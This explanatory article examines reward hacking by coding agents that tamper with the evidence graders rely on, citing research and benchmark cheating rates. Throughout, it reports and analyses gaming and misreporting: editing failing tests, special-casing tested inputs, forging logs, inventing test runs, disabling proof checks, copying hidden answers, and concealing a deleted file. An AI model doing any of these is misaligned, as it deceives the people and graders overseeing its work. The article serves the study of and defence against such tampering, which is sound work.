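# Reward hacking by tampering with the evidence a reasoning constraint relies on

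## What does it mean to require that an agent's conclusion rest on evidence?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure's designers wanted it to track. One proposed defence is an evidence requirement, a rule that an agent's conclusion, typically "the task is done", must follow from evidence the agent cites, such as test results, logs or the outputs of programs it ran. Most work on the idea concerns coding agents, since anyone can run code and see what it does. However, coding agents can often write to the files that supply the evidence, which weakens the requirement.

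### Agents, tests and rewards

A coding agent is a language model that works in steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command or opening a file. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a final message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" and control returns to the user.

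The harness records tool output, which is what a program returned, while the model writes the final message itself. The loop ends when that message arrives, whether or not it agrees with the earlier outputs. The transcript is the stored record of messages, tool calls and outputs. Many programs also write logs, which are files that record what the program did and when.

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value. Suppose an agent must write a function that counts the days between two dates, and the user supplies five unit tests. The function passes four but fails the fifth, whose input is 28 February 2024 and 1 March 2024. The expected value is 2, but the function ignores leap days and returns 1.

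Unit tests also serve as a source of reward. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader is the program, person or other model that reads the evidence and sets the score. For code, it is often just a test suite. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write *r*\* for what the developers want and *r̃* for the score they can compute, and call the difference *r*\* − *r̃* the proxy gap. Training optimises *r̃*. Any two attempts that pass the tests earn the same reward, however they got there, and if the easier route is dishonest, training will tend to find it.

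The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a developer's own training runs, in which some agents that had to repair a bug downloaded the published fix from the project's upstream source. The tests passed, but the reward did not measure whether the agents could have worked out the repair from the bug report.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy score "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Five tests on a date function fall far short of that standard. A function that is right only on the five tested pairs of dates scores as well as one that is right on all pairs.

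### Does the term apply outside training?

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, used the term "reward hacking" in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) for models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of its evaluation tasks. METR acknowledged in a footnote that the models received no reward for their scores, but it read the cheating as a sign of habits that had earned reward in training. The essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that the behaviour could have other causes, such as persistence that well-designed training instilled and that then led to cheating. It separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", where training reinforces something the developers did not want, from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task set out in its instructions. The two often occur together, but a model can also learn to flatter its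 raters without gaming any task, or learn to game tasks from training in which every outcome label was correct.

Researchers do not agree on what "reward hacking" covers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls the behaviour "specification gaming" when it occurs in deployment, and notes that other researchers use "reward hacking" for the behaviour in both training and deployment. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the term in this broad sense. The distinction matters a lot to someone who wants to know where the behaviour came from and how to train it away. It matters less for evidence, and the broad sense is the useful one here, because an edited test misleads a grader in the same way whether the score feeds a training run, a benchmark or a customer's decision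 to accept the code.

### Evidence before the verdict

Developers can require an agent's verdict to rest on evidence by constraining the format of its output, by using a grader to check whether the verdict follows from the cited evidence, or by running a causal test in which they change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

The format rule is the mildest of these, since it only requires the agent to write its evidence before its verdict. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave a model a template of this kind and asked whether two patches (sets of changes to a program) would produce the same test results. The model could read the repository but not run it. It had to write numbered premises about what each patch changes, then trace the execution for every test, and then state its conclusion.

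One pair of patches came from Django, a framework for building websites. Both seemed to print the last two digits of a year, and without the template the model labeled them equivalent. To fill in the template's trace, it looked up the function `format`, which Django redefines in the patched file to accept dates and not plain numbers, so one of the patches crashes.

On 170 deliberately hard pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent took about 2.8 times as many steps. Ugare and Chandra write that with the template the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but their own error analysis suggests this is too strong. In a second experiment, some of the remaining errors occurred because the model assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. A template can include a required trace, but it can't be used to check whether that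 trace is real or merely plausible. Ugare and Chandra also scored only the final yes or no, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the agent based its verdicts on the traces.

The "witness or wager" proposal goes further and ties the reward to the evidence itself. Every output must come with a checkable witness, such as an outside citation, code, or intermediate steps. Where no proof is available yet, the model may add a probability estimate based on whatever evidence it can show, but a verifiable witness always earns more. The proposal states the incentive as *Pq* > *R* − *C*, where *P* is the penalty for lying, *q* the probability that verification catches the lie, *R* the reward for an answer with no reasoning shown, and *C* the cost of supplying the witness.

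The sign of *C* looks wrong because, as the inequality stands, honesty becomes easier to sustain when witnesses are harder to produce. If an answer earns the same *R* with or without its workings, the agent does better by showing them when *R* − *C* > *R* − *Pq*, which simplifies to *Pq* > *C*. Both versions depend heavily on *q*, which in turn depends on the checker. A witness that the agent can forge does not raise *q*.

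### A grader that checks the step from evidence to verdict

Current graders use much more than a test score. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks that tests whether coding agents can act like senior engineers, a verifier captures the transcript and every change the agent made to the code. For 44 of the tasks, it also runs checks such as the repository's own tests. A grading model receives all of this and can run the code itself. It must mark each criterion pass, partial or fail and give a rationale that cites the evidence. The test results count as evidence but never directly as a score. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) includes instructions for a similar grader, which must treat an agent's statement that eight tests pass as unverified until it has checked.

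*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a protocol. The system splits a finished run into separate claims, works out what must hold for each claim to be true, checks those conditions and stores the results in a certificate. It grades evidence as "record" if it appears only in the transcript and "world" if it comes from examining or running what the agent delivered. For the date function, a line in the transcript that reports a passing test is record evidence, and a fresh run of the function is world evidence. If a claim needs world evidence, record evidence cannot satisfy it. The system also derives the acceptance criteria from the task description and the state of the files before the agent started, without seeing the agent's account, so the agent cannot reduce the task to "the provided tests pass".

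Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 command-line tasks for which some recorded attempts had passed and others had failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first or tied for first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 when the same underlying model simply scored transcripts. It also rejected a solution that the benchmark had given full marks. The task was to compute an eigenvector quickly, and the agent's shortcut violated the task's stated condition on an input that the official tests didn't include. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. Carelessness about rounding errors would also explain much of it, although the agent submitted the shortcut after its own stress test had found a failure of the same kind.

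All those judgments still pass through language models. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved more of the authority into fixed code. Their model proposes pieces of evidence, and the harness decides whether to admit each one and how to grade it. A slot in the certificate starts as "open", becomes "filled" when it holds prose, "cited" when the prose points to an existing file and line, and "witnessed" only when the harness itself has run something and observed the result. If the model merely writes that it reproduced a crash, the slot can reach "cited" at most. The code then refuses any verdict whose requirements remain unmet. With a model called GLM-5, the method raised the F1 score for spotting patches that deserve rejection (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.256 to 0.543. He and colleagues point out that "cited" is a weak grade, because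 a reference can exist without supporting the sentence that cites it.

An agent can reach the correct verdict while misstating the evidence for it. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) describes an experiment in which all 122 verdicts were correct, yet sixteen responses misreported facts and eleven others claimed more than the evidence supported. A grader that compares only verdicts would have passed all 27 of those responses. In another experiment, models reported the facts correctly but failed to reach the verdict that those facts called for.

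### Changing the evidence to see whether the verdict moves

A conclusion can agree with the evidence without being based on it. A model may settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it, and a grader who reads the result will find nothing wrong. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Earlier tests cut a model's reasoning short or planted errors in it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that such edits also remove or falsify information, so the answer may change for that reason rather than because it depended on the argument. They instead shuffle the steps without changing their wording and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. When this measure was used as an extra training reward for correct answers, Gemma-3-4B, a small model, reached 46.8% accuracy on five sets of unfamiliar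 puzzles, compared with 41.8% when only correct answers were rewarded. Shuffling can miss an answer's dependence on the argument when the steps are independent of one another, because reordering them barely lowers the answer's probability even if the answer depends heavily on them.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest version of the test in *Breaking the Chain*. They chose tasks in which the model first fills in an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule then determines the answer. For example, if a grade is the number of items ticked on a rubric, anyone who changes a tick knows what the new grade must be. The four benchmarks covered chemistry grading (RiceChem), fact-checking against sub-questions (AVeriTeC), claims about tables (TabFact) and predicting a program's output from a trace of its variables (CRUXEval). They tested twelve models with between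 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters.

The model first reads the input, fills in the structure and answers. Somov and colleagues then edit the structure, leave the input unchanged, and have the model answer again from the edited version. If the structure was right, they introduce an error, and if it was wrong, they correct it. In one grading example, a model ticked seven items and gave a 7, then correctly gave a 6 after the researchers unticked one. They report how often the first answer matched the model's own structure, and how often both the first and second answers matched. The difference is the share of cases in which the model's first answer was consistent with its structure but its second did not follow the edit.

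On three benchmarks the gap averaged around 18 to 23 percentage points. It was about 7 points on TabFact, mainly because the models' answers seldom matched their own structures even before the edits. Using a larger model did not reliably close the gap. On CRUXEval, the largest model's answers agreed with its own program traces 74% of the time, but also followed the edited trace in only 16% of cases. Somov and colleagues suspect that a model good at reading code computes the output from the source instead of using the trace. The larger models did much better on the grading task, where the grade has to come from the rubric. Models also followed edits that broke a correct structure more readily than edits that repaired a wrong one.

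Telling the models more forcefully to obey the structure helped little and sometimes hurt. Training on preferred examples helped on some benchmarks. It raised one 8-billion-parameter model's stricter score on the grading task from 0.52 to 0.73, but did nothing for the same model on fact-checking. The large improvement came from making the model pass its structure to a tool that applied the rule, which brought the gap below 3 points in most configurations. Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the failure came from difficulty applying the rule. This evidence is not conclusive, because a tool that computes the answer also removes the model's opportunity to ignore the structure. All twelve models were open, and the six Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the figures may not carry over to the agents companies deploy today.

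A causal test measures whether the verdict depends on the evidence, so an agent can pass it perfectly even when the evidence is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. The researchers changed the intermediate value in the trace from 4 to 7, which made the "faithful" answer 14. That answer follows correctly from the altered trace, but it is not what the program returns.

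### The date function, with honest evidence and without

When the evidence has not been tampered with, the requirement exposes many unsupported conclusions. Suppose the test output for the date function shows four passes and one failure. An agent that announces success and cites nothing has broken the format rule. If it cites the output, a grader can see that the claim does not follow. An agent that chose its verdict before running the tests is harder to detect, because the verdict may happen to match the output. The causal test helps here by changing the failure to a pass, or a pass to a failure. If the agent writes "done" either way, the test results did not affect its decision.

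Evidence tampering means making the evidence indicate a success that didn't happen, by altering the evidence, inventing it, or fitting the work to it. The agent whose fifth test fails can do this in four ways. After any of them, its inference from "five tests passed" to "the function works" looks the same as an honest agent's.

- It can edit the fifth test to expect 1 instead of 2, in which case the grader has trusted a file that the agent could change.
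- It can special-case the input, which means writing code that recognises the tested dates and returns 2 for them while other leap years stay wrong. The grader has trusted five pairs of dates to stand for all dates.
- It can write a false log that records five passes, and the grader has trusted a file without knowing which program wrote it.
- It can report a test run that never happened, and the grader has trusted the agent's message in place of a tool output.

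## Why does the requirement fail when the agent controls the evidence?

An evidence requirement governs the step from the evidence to the conclusion. It places no condition on the earlier step, from the state of the code to the evidence, and all four kinds of tampering with the date function exploit that earlier step. The argument goes like this:

1. The grader accepts "the function works" if it follows from the evidence the agent cites, here "five tests passed".
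2. Five passes support that conclusion only because wrong code would normally fail at least one test.
3. An agent that tampers in any of those four ways can produce five passes with wrong code.
4. The conclusion then follows from the cited evidence just as well as before, so the agent has met the requirement and the conclusion is false.

In an honest run, the agent can affect the evidence only by changing the code, and it bases its conclusion on that evidence. If the agent can write to the tests or logs, it can also change the evidence directly. The requirement only concerns the step from evidence to conclusion, which is the same in both cases.

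The causal test has the same blind spot, because researchers who set the evidence by hand override whatever produced it.

### How much is a pass worth?

Bayes' rule puts a number on the damage. Suppose that 60% of the functions an agent submits are right, before anyone has looked at a test. Honest tests pass right code 95% of the time and wrong code 10% of the time. In terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right) ÷ P(pass | wrong)

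A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying these by the tests' likelihood ratio, 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, gives odds of 14.25 to 1, or 93%.

If the agent turns a share *t* of its failing runs into passes, whether or not the code is correct, then correct code passes with probability 0.95 + 0.05*t* and incorrect code with probability 0.10 + 0.90*t*.

| Failing runs turned into passes | Right code that passes | Wrong code that passes | Belief after a pass |
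|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 96% | 28% | 84% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 55% | 73% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the bottom row, every submission passes, so a pass doesn't change the grader's belief. The grader's belief after a pass falls fastest over the first few percent of tampering, and it drops below 90% once the agent alters about 7% of its failing runs.

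These beliefs assume the grader knows the rate of tampering. A grader who doesn't will remain 93% confident that a passing submission is correct. If the agent alters 80% of failing runs, about 92 of every 100 submissions pass and 33 of those are wrong, but the uninformed grader expects about six to be wrong.

Tampering makes reported failures rarer but doesn't weaken them as evidence. The agent hides the same share of failures for right and wrong code, so *t* cancels out of the ratio, and a reported failure means a 92% chance that the code is wrong with or without tampering. An agent's admission that a test failed is therefore good evidence even when its reports of success are nearly worthless.

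An agent can sometimes defeat the requirement without altering any evidence. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) describes how an agent that can query a checker before committing itself can keep the claims that pass and drop the rest. Suppose each test run has an independent 10% chance of passing wrong code. An agent that runs the tests up to twenty times and cites only a run that passed will obtain a pass for 88% of wrong programs. That pass raises belief that the code is correct from 60% to just 63%, even though the cited log is genuine.

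### The corrupted reward channel

Researchers studied the general form of this problem well before coding agents existed. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what a learner can find out when its reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

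In a situation, or state, *s*, the true reward is *Ṙ*(*s*) and the robot observes the reward *R̂*(*s*). A corruption function *C* connects them: *R̂*(*s*) = *C*(*s*, *Ṙ*(*s*)). In most states *C* returns the true reward unchanged, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem for the case in which any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. A strategy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than a strategy that knows both functions from the start. Under the theorem, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst strategy.

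For any given world, the proof constructs a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − *Ṙ*(*s*) and the corruption function flips the reward back before applying the original corruption. Both worlds yield the same observed rewards, so the robot behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the same total, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. If the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out a world in which the cake reward is the false one.

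A grader that sees only a log of five passes is in the robot's position. It can't tell correct code with an accurate log from incorrect code with a doctored log, and more logs from the same source don't help.

The theorem allows every kind of corruption, a very generous assumption, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising. Their second result is more troubling. It assumes that the number of corrupt states is limited, some states are guaranteed to be safe, and high rewards are plentiful. Even then, a robot that treats observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt and 1 is the worst possible regret. Pursuing the true reward is not enough if the robot has no way to learn which evidence is corrupt.

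The requirement fails because the robot learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so its only evidence about the shower's reward comes from the shower itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered feedback in which one state can carry information about another. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the robot can observe both rewards from either state. If it observes from both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be true, because they could be false only if both states were corrupt. A robot that sees only the reward of its current state gets the same two numbers but can't tell whether both are true, since either could be false.

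Their general condition is that the robot can learn the truth about a state if it can observe that state from at least one state known to be safe. It can also learn the truth by observing from more than 2*q* states when at most *q* are corrupt, because a majority must then be right. For code, the agent's workspace corresponds to the shower, and a clean machine on which somebody else runs the tests corresponds to the kitchen next door, where the robot can ask a person about showering.

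In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a corresponding result for language models trained on the verdicts of an automatic verifier. They define a hack as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Because training responds only to the verdicts, the complete training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict and model parameter, has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or many of them are hacks. A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases, and no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers.

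The theorem doesn't apply to a monitor that has outside information. Its proof treats every labelling of the accepted answers as possible, but a person who reads the code already knows a good deal about what correct code looks like, and that knowledge counts as outside information.

Moya and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a small model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The researchers had taught the model the hack beforehand, so the experiment can't show how often hacking arises naturally, but it suggests that a modest number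 of checks from outside the verifier can greatly reduce it.

The grader still has to use such checks well. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the theorem into a game for language models. A scorekeeper's reports either suddenly reverse or don't, and the model must judge whether the scorekeeper is honest. The model can't tell from the reports alone, but a single verified result settles it. Given that result, Qwen2.5-72B caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. Current graders may well do better, since Qwen2.5-72B is an old model and had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning. Still, a grader that distrusts everyone would waste much of the verified record's value.

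### Tampering with the score and tampering with its inputs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) moved from studying what a learner can know to studying what an agent has an incentive to do. In their causal diagrams, an agent can have an incentive to cause an event only if the event lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

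They distinguished reward function tampering, where the agent changes the rule that turns information into a score, from input tampering, where it corrupts the information the rule uses. In their example of input tampering, an agent in a simulated room earns reward for each diamond it can see in a goal area. It can carry diamonds there, or it can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. For a coding agent, changing the program that computes the score would be reward function tampering, and forging a log would be input tampering. Editing a unit test could be either, depending on whether the tests count as part of the grader or as input to it.

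Input tampering also differs from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly designed rule but leaves the information accurate. Special-casing is gaming in this sense, because the tests ran and the code passed them.

The 2019 paper also gives a reason why agents might leave evidence alone for a while. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has less incentive to cover the lens because it needs an accurate picture to find its way around. With separate cameras, it can cover the reward function's lens and still see. Similarly, a coding agent needs real test results while it debugs, but not once it has given up on the bug. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. In 456 agent runs that people had examined and labelled for reward hacking, exploits typically began partway through a run, after legitimate work.

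*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "measurement tampering" for when an AI system subverts several measurements of an outcome so that they all indicate success even though the outcome didn't occur. One of the paper's examples is a code model that forces its unit tests to pass. When all measurements indicate success, the paper calls the case a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it didn't.

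Roger and colleagues then tried to train detectors to distinguish tampering from real success without any labelled examples of tampering. In one dataset, short programs may remove a diamond from a simulated vault, and three measurements check for its shine, its hardness and the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. A program can take the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the other two readings. The best detectors did almost as well here as detectors trained on the true answers. On a dataset about whether functions were correct, which is much closer to a coding agent's work, none of them beat the simplest baseline. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether this was due to the detectors or the dataset. They also used fixed examples, so the experiment did not test the detectors against an agent trying to evade them.

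Later work studies agents with real files rather than simulated vaults. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) covers agents that build machine-learning models in a workspace that may also hold the evaluation code. The agent can raise its score by improving the model or by compromising the measurement. The benchmark compares the score the agent sees with a reference score from an untouched copy of the evaluation code, and a gap between them suggests that the measurement was compromised. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness from one round to the next. A tampered component survives into later rounds, and the damage can build up.

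### Why the requirement makes tampering pay

If a grader accepts claims without evidence, an agent that can't fix the date function can write "done" and collect the reward, so it has no reason to tamper with evidence. Once the grader requires evidence, the agent has to either do the work honestly or tamper with the evidence to get the reward. On a hard task, tampering may take much less effort.

Suppose success earns a reward *R*. Honest work succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*. Tampering costs *k*, and with probability *q* the grader catches it and imposes a penalty *P*. Tampering then pays better when

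(1 − *q*)*R* − *qP* − *k* > *pR* − *c*

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 if it is caught tampering, with 0.1 deducted for the effort of honest work and 0.02 for the effort of tampering. If honest work succeeds 95% of the time, it has the higher expected reward once the grader catches more than 6.5% of tampering. If honest work succeeds 30% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 39%. These numbers are invented, but in general the incentive to tamper is greatest on tasks where honest work is least likely to succeed, which are also the tasks where a false success would be hardest to notice by other means.

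The agent doesn't have to work any of this out, since training reinforces whatever scored well. Telling the agent not to cheat doesn't remove the difference in reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced reward hacking in all four models tested. Prompts that prohibited it delayed and reduced the behavior but didn't prevent it.

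Economists have studied tests that the person being tested can fake. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker of unknown quality over time. A bad worker can see which test the employer has chosen and can fake a good worker's result at a cost. To keep this unprofitable, the employer has to limit how intensively she tests. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Perez-Richet and Skreta in which candidates can falsify a test's inputs at a cost. The best response in that model is to set the pass mark above the real standard, so that even qualified candidates must exert some effort to pass. Both remedies depend on faking being costly. An agent that can overwrite a text file needs almost no effort to fake the evidence, so they would do little to deter it.

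Written justifications are open to the same pressure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that revised its own prompts to score higher with a judge model. One revision raised the share of rationales the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

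### Traces, separate channels and proofs

Does the requirement then give no protection at all? That would go too far, and there are three good objections to it.

Tampering requires extra actions, and those actions leave traces. An agent can make a false claim without doing anything else, but to back it with a false log, it must write the log, and the harness may record the command. An edited test differs from the original, special-cased code contains the special cases, and an invented test run has no matching tool call. The 2019 paper includes a formal version of this point. If a reward function has access to the full history of actions and observations, and some fixed way of doing the task reliably works, then a reward function exists that avoids input tampering. However, the reward function constructed in the paper simply rewards that one way of doing the task, so the designers might as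 well have programmed the behavior directly.

Traces also help only if they lie beyond the agent's reach and somebody looks at them. Roger and colleagues hope that failed tampering will often give itself away, as when an agent hacks one of two cameras and the footage no longer matches, but they accept that wholly successful tampering leaves no sign in the measurements. The signs must then come from a record of what the agent did. Zheng and colleagues compared two ways to determine whether an agent had actually used an exploit that its task made available. With records from the surrounding infrastructure, their system was right 96% of the time, against 36% for a detector that read only the transcript. A transcript omits, among other things, how the grader assembled its inputs. (Whether the agent's own reasoning gives it away is a separate question.)

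Protecting one source of evidence helps far more than adding sources the agent can corrupt. This answers the second objection, that several independent sources are harder to corrupt together. Suppose the grader has two sources of test results and the agent turns 80% of failures into passes in each, independently. Two passes then raise the grader's belief from 60% to 69%, only slightly more than the 64% from one source. If the agent can't tamper with one of the two sources, two passes raise the belief to 94%, and nearly all of that increase comes from the intact source.

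This objection depends mostly on the channels being independent. Three logs in a directory the agent can write to are effectively one channel, because the same access lets the agent alter all three. Channels can also share errors that don't come from tampering. Wahi points out that a varied panel of judges may still have a common weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, and that new test inputs and new judges solve different problems. New inputs expose an agent that memorised the old ones, but they don't reveal a judge's bias if the same judge scores them.

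The third objection seems the best of the three. Some evidence can be verified without trusting its source. If an agent says that 8,051 is not a prime number and cites 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. A formal proof works the same way on a larger scale. A program called a proof checker examines every step, so an agent gains nothing by inventing one. Only the statement to be proved and the checker need protection from tampering.

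A test log, by contrast, is valuable only because of how and when it was produced. The words "5 passed" are worthless if the agent typed them instead of running the tests. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) examines this difference in an experiment with computer networks. The researchers replayed successful runs with clean evidence, readings from the wrong router, substituted records, and readings taken before a fault and kept after it. A judge that reads only the content may find all of these satisfactory. For the date function, the equivalent of the outdated readings is a genuine log from before the agent changed the code.

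A grader can often turn the weaker kind of evidence into the stronger kind. If the agent hands over its code as well as its log, the grader can ignore the log and rerun the tests on a clean machine. But repeating a check doesn't always help. In one task that Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer or company. It downloaded the hidden answers and submitted a file of groupings derived from them. The file was correct, and fresh checks would have confirmed this. But the grader couldn't tell from the file whether the agent had inferred the groups from the data, since a copied answer and an inferred one look alike.

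Proofs need more care than the objection suggests, because the agent may control the checker's settings or the statement being proved. Zheng and colleagues found a theorem-proving task in which the grader rebuilt the agent's proof from scratch in a separate environment, but used the settings that came with the submission. One of those settings disabled the check that makes a proof trustworthy, so an invalid proof received full marks. The principle still holds, because a checker is not guarded if the agent can change its settings. The statement being proved must be guarded too. An agent that can write its own statement could validly prove that the date function is right in every year without a leap day, and the proof would not cover leap years.

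### Integrity and coverage

Tampering can defeat a test in two ways that need different fixes. Evidence has integrity if the checking process produced it and nothing was altered. Editing a test, forging a log and inventing an output are failures of integrity. Evidence has coverage if, when intact, it would distinguish correct work from incorrect work. Special-casing is a failure of coverage. The log is accurate, but five pairs of dates are too few to distinguish a working function from a list of five answers.

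In the Bayesian example, let *b* be the chance that wrong code passes intact tests and *t*, as before, the share of failures the agent turns into passes. Wrong code then passes with probability *b* + *t*(1 − *b*), which is at least as large as either *b* or *t*. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore at most the smaller of 1/*b* and 1/*t*. If the agent alters 80% of failing runs, a pass can raise belief that the code is correct only from 60% to about 65%, even if the tests themselves make no mistakes. If the agent special-cases every input, *b* goes to 1, and belief stays at about 60% however well the log is protected.

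A grader that receives only passing results can't distinguish a score that measures the wrong thing from an agent that interferes with the measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that these problems need very different remedies. The first requires a better score, while the second requires an architecture in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal.

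Cryptography helps only with the integrity of evidence, and only from the moment of signing. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a signature doesn't establish that the content is valid, and recommends asking which property a piece of evidence supports, by what mechanism and under which trust assumptions. A compromised system can correctly sign false evidence, which *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) calls "evidence laundering".

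An evidence requirement does protect against false success when these conditions hold together:

- At least one source of evidence lies outside the agent's reach, or the sources it can't corrupt form a guaranteed majority.
- The evidence describes the version of the work that the agent submitted.
- Wrong work, of the kind this agent is likely to produce, would have changed the evidence.
- The grader bases its verdict on that evidence and not on the agent's account of it.

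The first two concern integrity, and designers can largely secure them through engineering, though many haven't. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches and found only two whose records were cryptographically protected or would reveal tampering. Everitt and colleagues also doubted that isolation and encryption would hold indefinitely against increasingly capable agents, so they preferred designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

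Coverage is a different kind of problem because it depends on what the task means. Zheng and colleagues divide the integrity of an evaluation into seven conditions. Software can check the six structural ones, but it can only record the seventh, whether the evaluation captures the intended task, for someone to judge. They examined six standard isolation mechanisms. Giving the grader a separate environment removed most of the exposure under four of the structural conditions, but none of the six mechanisms affected whether the tests captured the task.

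## How often do current agents tamper, and what does training do to the rate?

How much a grader should trust a passing test depends on *t*, the share of failing runs that an agent turns into passes by tampering. Researchers seldom report *t*. They usually report the share of all runs, or of all passes, in which the agent cheated, and they tend to count tampering together with other kinds of cheating. For recent agents, these rates range from below 1% to above 60%.

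### Rates in tests

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. They span 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

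| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. All of these estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to rank it against the models with the closest scores, but clearly separates it from Grok 4.7.

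Tampering makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. In the earlier Bayesian example, 39% of runs failed honest tests. An agent that tampered in 4.1% of all runs, always after a failure, would turn about one failure in ten into a pass. After a pass, the probability that the code is correct would then be 88%, compared with 93% for an honest agent. It would be 92% at a tampering rate of 0.8%, and 73% at Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate of 18.6%.

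This calculation treats every case of cheating as tampering, which overstates the damage. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That is a serious fault, but the cache did have more free space afterwards, so the evidence of success was accurate.

The same models had much higher rates in other tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested them on an unfinished Goodhart Labs benchmark made up of honeypots, which are environments with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although both had a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios. Most of Fable's cheating occurred in two environments, and its rate was close to zero in almost all the others.

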